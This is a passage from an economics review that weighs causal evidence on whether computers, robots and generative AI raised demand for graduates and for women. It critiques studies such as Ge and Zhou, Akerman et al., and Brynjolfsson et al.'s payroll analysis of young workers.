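Ge and Zhou's explanation is that robots replace physical work, which men do more of, and computers replace mental work, which women do more of. This need not contradict Beaudry and Lewis, because the two studies mean different things by mental work. Ge and Zhou's rating of "brain" skill, taken from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, puts secretaries at the 88th percentile. A computer that does a secretary's filing and typing therefore replaces "brain" skill by their measure, but routine work in Autor, Levy and Murnane's classification.

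Nationally, the gender gap fell by 10 log points, from 26 to 16, and robots account for about half a point of that fall. The computer estimate implies that the gap would have fallen by about 6.4 log points more if computing equipment had not grown after 1990.

Ge and Zhou inferred how much computing equipment each commuting zone had with a shift-share calculation like the one for towns A and B, using 24 industries. Their instrument repeats the calculation with the amount of computing equipment each industry had in 1990. This protects the estimate from industries' later buying decisions, but both the measure and the instrument depend on the same local industry mix. If finance or oil differed from other industries in some way that affected women's pay, the instrument would also reflect that difference.

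Oil booms could bias the estimate. By 2015 mining and oil refining had more computing equipment per worker than finance, so many of the zones that count as heavily computerised are in Texas and Louisiana. An oil boom that raised men's pay relative to women's there would look like an effect of computers. When Ge and Zhou dropped the 1% of zones with the highest computer adoption, the estimate fell from 4.1 to 3.3 and was significant only at the 10% level.

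They also tested whether later computer adoption was associated with changes in the gender gap between 1970 and 1990. They found no association and took this as evidence against an earlier trend. But with the full controls, the placebo estimate is −0.3 with a standard error of 4.7, so an earlier trend as large as the main result could easily have gone unnoticed. The version with only regional controls is more informative, because its main estimate is 6.3 and its placebo estimate is −0.9 with a standard error of 2.5.

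The two studies of women also use different parts of the variation between places. Beaudry and Lewis removed differences in PCs that came from a city's industries, whereas Ge and Zhou's measure uses only those differences. If a bank in an educated city gives its staff more PCs than banks elsewhere do, only the first study's measure captures it. The first study also covers the arrival of the PC, while the second mostly covers later years. Early office computers may have helped women and later systems hurt them, but neither study tests this, and I would not rely much on this explanation because each estimate has its own problems.

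### A broadband queue and a tax break

Two European studies come closer to an experiment because a government decision changed what firms could get or what they paid for it.

In *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015), Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad studied a Norwegian public programme that extended broadband across the country. Its funding was limited, so some municipalities got access before others. This let the researchers compare pay and output at firms with access to broadband and at similar firms still waiting for it. Broadband improved the pay, employment prospects and productivity of skilled workers and worsened those of unskilled workers. It seemed to help skilled workers with non-routine abstract tasks and to replace unskilled workers in routine ones, much as the task model predicts.

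Norway did not roll out broadband in random order. The comparison would be biased if the authorities had first connected places where skilled pay was already rising, so it relies on the order having little to do with such trends. Most Norwegian offices also had computers before they had broadband, so the study measures the effect of connecting computers, which may differ from the effect of introducing them.

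Gaggl and Wright (2017), in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, studied a British tax allowance that let only small firms write off the whole cost of ICT investment in the first year. Firms just under the size limit should be much like those just over it apart from the tax break, so differences between their workforces are likely to come from the extra ICT. The investment mainly raised demand for non-routine cognitive work. Inequality within firms also rose, and firms changed how they organised their work.

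This deals well with reverse causation, because Parliament did not set the limit to suit any one firm's hiring. But the results apply to small firms near the limit and to the first few years after a purchase. Replacing routine staff may take longer than giving the remaining staff better tools, so results from those years could easily miss the loss of routine jobs.

The main results of both studies compare workers by skill or by task. Unfortunately, neither study examines women's relative pay or employment in the same way, though these designs could help settle the disagreement between the two American studies.

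### What local comparisons leave out

Comparisons between cities, like comparisons between industries, miss any effect that computers have everywhere at once. To include such effects, economists need a model of the whole economy, which requires stronger assumptions.

*Changes in Between-Group Inequality* (2019), by Burstein, Morales and Vogel, models how workers, grouped by characteristics such as age, sex and education, sort into occupations and into work with or without a computer. The keyboard survey shows which groups work in which occupations and which use computers. When computers improve, the groups that use them most gain first.

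As a rough calculation, suppose computers make everyone who uses one 10% more productive and pay rises to match, before anyone changes jobs. In the 1993 survey, 70% of graduates used a computer, compared with 35% of people with only a high school diploma, so graduates' average pay would rise by 7.0% and high school graduates' by 3.5%. Women's average pay would rise by 5.3% and men's by 4.1%. The skill gap would therefore change about three times as much as the gender gap.

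If computers let each clerk handle more paperwork, the price of paperwork falls, and clerks may lose some or all of their gain. Since many clerks are women, this could wipe out the small advantage women gained from using computers more than men. The lower price could also push clerks into other occupations and reduce pay there.

Burstein, Morales and Vogel found that computerisation alone accounted for roughly 60% of the rise in the American skill premium between 1984 and 2003. Together with shifts in demand between occupations, it accounted for roughly 80%. They also found that computerisation contributed to changes in the gender gap, as Taniguchi and Yamada note in *The Race between Technological Progress and Female Advancement* (2021), an earlier version of their OECD study.

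The 60% estimate is not comparable with the 30–50% in Autor and colleagues' working paper, which was a share of the speed-up in demand growth. It also depends on the assumption that computer use shows who works well with computers. If employers gave computers to office staff for some other reason, the model would overstate what graduates gained from them. Comparing groups within the same occupation makes overstatement less likely, but it doesn't remove the doubt raised by the German findings on pencils.

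Caunedo, Jaume and Keller (2023), in *Occupational Exposure to Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, studied all equipment, not only computers. They worked out which equipment each occupation uses, how fast it improved and how easily it can replace workers. Improvements in equipment accounted for almost all the movement of American workers between occupations from 1984 to 2015. If equipment could replace workers equally easily in every occupation, these improvements would account for 17% of the movement.

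So whether better tools replaced the people who used them mattered more than how fast the tools improved. For example, a faster computer may force a typist, but not an architect, to look for another job. A single elasticity between computers and women or graduates averages over such cases, so its value will depend on which jobs each group holds at the time. But this result is about where people work, and it cannot be used to calculate what percentage of the skill premium or the gender gap computers explain. It also covers lorries and machine tools as well as PCs.

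### Stronger for skill than for women

The causal evidence is clearly better for skilled labour than for female labour. Studies of American cities, Norwegian municipalities and British small firms all found that new technology favoured graduates or the kind of work graduates do. These settings differ greatly, and the studies have different weaknesses. For example, a hidden trend in educated American cities cannot explain differences between British firms on either side of a tax threshold. I would still be suspicious of any particular estimate of the share of the national trend that technology explains, because the local estimates imply too large a change when scaled up to the whole country, and the economy-wide figures depend on a model.

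The two local designs give effects of opposite sign for women. Beaudry and Lewis have the better measure of computers, because they count PCs in workplaces, and their result fits the occupational evidence that women moved into computerised jobs. But most of the effect seems to have occurred before most of the PCs were installed. Ge and Zhou's result fits the loss of clerical work, but could partly reflect the effects of oil. My guess is that computers raised demand for women's labour in the 1980s, mostly by making cognitive skill more valuable, but I am much less confident of this than I am that they raised demand for graduates.

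A repeat of the Norwegian study with separate results for men and women would help more than another comparison of American cities. It would need to divide each sex by education and earlier occupation, since broadband may have affected female accountants and female typists in opposite ways.

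## Applying the same tests to robots and artificial intelligence

Generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, has spread through workplaces much faster than computers did. About 26% of American workers used it on the job in late 2024 and 43% in early 2026, according to surveys that Henseke (2026) cites in *From Exposure to Adoption*. Computer use rose from 25% in 1984 to 47% in 1993. Few surveys have kept up, so many studies of AI and jobs measure exposure instead of use.

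### Exposure and use

Exposure is a judgement about how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Raters, some of them AI models, mark the tasks on a list that qualify. The result does not depend on whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

Suppose financial advisers spend 60% of their time writing letters and summarising reports, and AI could speed up both. Every adviser then has an exposure of 60%. But one bank bans chatbots to protect customers' data, while another buys one and trains its staff to use it. An exposure study would give both banks the same score, although AI has changed the work in only one.

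Chatbot use at work differs widely between employers that encourage it and those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work. Where employers encouraged use and also provided a chatbot and training, 93% had. Bans were rare but persisted in some jobs, including financial advice and law.

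Some AI companies publish records of what people use their models for, which help researchers measure actual use as well as theoretical exposure. For computer and mathematical jobs, researchers at the AI company Anthropic put theoretical exposure at 94% but exposure based on actual use at only 33%, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*. But one company's customers are not a representative sample of all workers. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) found that estimates of AI's effects on employment and pay depend on which platform's records researchers use.

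Henseke analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, which included the closest equivalent of the American keyboard question. It asked whether they used AI at work "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as an example. About 12% said yes, and the share ranged from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Exposure therefore predicts use well, but about three-quarters of workers in the most exposed occupations did not use AI.

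Like the keyboard question, this one does not distinguish people who rarely use the tool from those who use it all day. The share of work hours spent using it is a better measure. American adults spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

The International Labour Organization's index, by Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), puts about a quarter of the world's workers in jobs with some exposure to AI and 3.3% in the highest category. According to Párraga Pérez's (2025) summary of the findings, clerical jobs are among the most exposed, and women are more exposed than men. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) also found women more exposed in most of 138 countries. Yet European women used AI less than men did, whereas American women had used computers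 more than men did.

| Share of workers who used the technology at work | Computers, US, 1984 | AI, 35 European countries, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 25.1% | 12% |
| Men | 21.6% | 13.8% |
| Women | 29.6% | 9.7% |

Women's occupations do not explain why they use AI less than men. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupation, with education, tasks and industry held fixed. The gap may be temporary, since Henseke cites a survey that found much smaller differences by late 2025. But *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) still found a gap after controlling for occupation, income and education.

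Use is also an imperfect measure. An invoice clerk can lose a job to software that only the finance director uses, just as a typist could lose one to a colleague's word processor. A comparison of users with non-users would miss that loss, but a measure of exposure would capture it.

### Robots and the European pay gap

Aksoy, Özcan and Philipp (2021), in *Robots and the gender pay gap in Europe*, found that industrial robots widened the gender pay gap across 20 European countries. Using an instrument for robot adoption, they estimated that a 10% increase in robots widened the gap by 1.8%. If that is a proportion of the gap, a gap of 20% would become about 20.4%. Robots raised both sexes' earnings, but men's more. Weinberg argued that computers helped women by reducing the need for strength, and by the same reasoning robots should have narrowed the gap.

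Men in medium- and high-skill occupations gained most. Similarly, computers seemed to raise pay most in jobs that men already held. The effect came mainly from countries with high gender inequality and countries that receive outsourced work. King's College London reports no marked effect in the countries that outsource work, most of which are in western Europe.

Robots narrowed the gap slightly in Ge and Zhou's American data, and in Albinowski and Lewandowski's European data they raised the employment share of women in their twenties. These results can all be correct if the effect depends on who holds the jobs that robots replace and who holds the jobs they make more productive. All three studies cover robots from before generative AI.

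### Women's jobs before ChatGPT

The best evidence that AI resembles computers in its association with women's employment also uses data from before generative AI. *AI and Women's Employment in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared detailed occupations in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019. On average, women's share of employment rose in occupations more exposed to AI, and the association was positive in almost every country.

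The link between AI exposure and women's share of employment was stronger where more women already worked and where women were better educated relative to men. Perhaps AI raised demand for women, and educated women were best placed to respond. But educated women might have moved into exposed occupations even without AI, and the occupational evidence on computers has the same problem. Since the study measures exposure to AI, it cannot show whether women's share rose most where employers used it.

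Albanesi's own explanation, according to Euronews (2025), starts with the automation of the 1990s, which affected many routine jobs that women held and led women to acquire new skills. This resembles the American finding that women moved from clerical into professional work. If Albanesi is right, some of the rise in women's share after 2011 was a delayed effect of computers rather than an effect of AI.

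For men and women together, the same research project found employment gains mostly in high-skill occupations and among younger workers, according to Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated*. The underlying study, *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe*, found little relation between exposure and wages. The gains in skilled work match the findings on computers, but without a rise in pay it is harder to tell whether they reflect greater demand for skilled workers or greater supply.

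### Young workers on American payrolls

Since 2022 the pattern for young workers has reversed, at least in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. From November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers.

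Employers hired fewer young people into these jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed occupations. The relative number of young workers in exposed jobs fell by about 21 log points while their relative wage stayed the same. By the demand index used for graduates, relative demand for these young workers therefore fell by the same amount, whatever the elasticity of substitution. If young people had simply lost interest in these jobs, their relative pay should have risen. The calculation would be wrong if bonuses or overtime, which the pay data exclude, changed a lot.

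But the fall in demand may not be due to AI. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with standard errors in brackets. The second column holds fixed the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | No controls | Graduate share held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −9.1 (5.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −4.5 (5.1) |
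| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | +1.3 (4.8) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | −2.9 (3.4) |

Controlling for education halves the estimate for the youngest group and leaves it less than two standard errors from zero. The control may remove part of a true effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. But it may also remove the effect of a separate problem for young graduates, such as schooling they missed in the pandemic. Controlling for exposure to interest rates makes almost no difference to the estimate.

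An earlier trend also complicates the evidence on AI. Employment in exposed occupations boomed relative to others during the pandemic and had started to lose ground before ChatGPT. By November 2022 it was roughly back at its 2018–2019 relative position, and it later fell about 17 points below that. A simple return to normal would have stopped in 2022, so this trend is a less serious problem than the 1960s trend for graduates. It still shows that employment in these occupations can change a lot without generative AI.

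The estimated effect also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points, and not statistically significant, in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Within professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The evidence is therefore strongest for office-based industries, and the 19% figure is a poor guide to the whole economy.

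Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude models. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. It showed no clear fall in occupations where people use AI more as an aid, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. This fits the task model's distinction between replacing workers and complementing them. Young workers' employment also fell most sharply in the states that use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

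Young women fared worse than young men, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues link to the occupations young women work in. Computer use was positively associated with women's share of employment in the long run, but women also lost many clerical jobs. Three and a half years is too short to see whether women will again move into better work. Exposed jobs make up a larger share of the payroll sample than of national employment, especially among women, so the difference between the sexes may be smaller nationally.

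### What happened to actual users

Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who used AI, which the American payroll study lacked. They linked survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They compared changes after November 2022 between users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not.

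Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and those who used them without encouragement earned about 4% more. But both groups already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots cannot explain the gaps. Krueger's pay premium for computer users may not have been caused by computers either, since DiNardo and Pischke found a similar premium for pencil users. The Danish data allow a more direct test because they include workers' pay in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. After the release, users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. The same was true of daily users.

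Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours or wage bills relative to others. Early-career employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in America, but it did not fall more where employers promoted chatbots. The estimates are consistent with adoption having lowered the early-career share by at most 0.14 percentage points, while the share actually fell by about 0.6 points. Promoting chatbots can therefore account for less than a quarter of the decline, unless AI also affected hiring at workplaces that did not promote it.

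If employers everywhere hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, comparing adopters with non-adopters would not reveal the effect. For the same reason, comparisons between industries and cities missed the effects of computers that were common to all of them. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But those non-users were all workers, so they would not include people whom nobody hired.

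The Danish data also end early. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI systems' scores on software engineering tests rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. The systems of 2026 are much stronger. The payroll gap they measure kept widening after the Danish records ended, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The Danish result is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on their users' pay, but it is weak evidence about AI in 2026.

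Other findings of no effect have similar limits. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* calculates that people use AI for so few hours that estimates from the Current Population Survey cannot rule out even the possibility that all of it turns into lost employment.

Changes in tasks are also hard to attribute to AI. In the European survey, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say it had created new ones. Henseke then grouped computer users by occupation and country. Groups that used AI more reported losing more tasks, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included a constant for each occupation. Adding industry constants had much the same effect in the OECD data on computers. Henseke also found no clear effect on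 tasks when using a shift-share instrument, which combined each occupation's exposure with AI use elsewhere.

### Graduates and office workers

So far, educated workers have used AI more than others, as they did computers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) used records of actual use to measure exposure to AI across 670 American occupations. Average exposure was 12–13% in occupations that require a degree and below 1% in those that require little preparation. European graduates were also more likely to use AI than other workers in equally exposed jobs.

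Computers widened gaps by education, but generative AI may have the opposite effect among the people who use it. In a randomised experiment by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), generative AI narrowed the productivity gap between more and less educated people. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, also report larger early gains for less skilled workers.

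AI can help users without a degree more than it helps graduates and still widen the overall gap in output between the two groups, if graduates are more likely to use it. Suppose a graduate writes ten reports a week and a colleague without a degree writes six. With AI they write twelve and nine, so the colleague's output rises from 60% of the graduate's to 75%. But if half of all graduates use AI and only a tenth of the others do, average output is 11 reports for graduates and 6.3 for the others, or 57% of the graduates' average. The gap could narrow again as more people take up AI.

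AI's effects differ most clearly from those of earlier computers in office work. Generative AI can do analysis and writing as well as filing and calculation. Clerical jobs are still among the most exposed, but so are jobs in law and software development, the kind of professional work that computers made more valuable in the task model. Young Americans lost ground in jobs such as software development and customer service.

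The payroll data cannot show whether demand for graduates as a group has fallen, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues report results by the usual share of graduates in each occupation, not by each worker's own schooling. Young people's employment fell about as much in more exposed jobs as in less exposed ones where over 70% of workers have degrees, but where fewer than 30% do, it fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. Employment changes therefore differed most by exposure among jobs that few graduates hold, which a simple shift in demand away from graduates would not produce.

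Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín infer from the recent drop in the American college wage premium that demand for graduates has fallen. Such a fall would contrast with the 1980s, when demand for graduates rose as computers spread. But the premium had already stopped rising around 2000, so the drop may partly continue a change that began long before ChatGPT.
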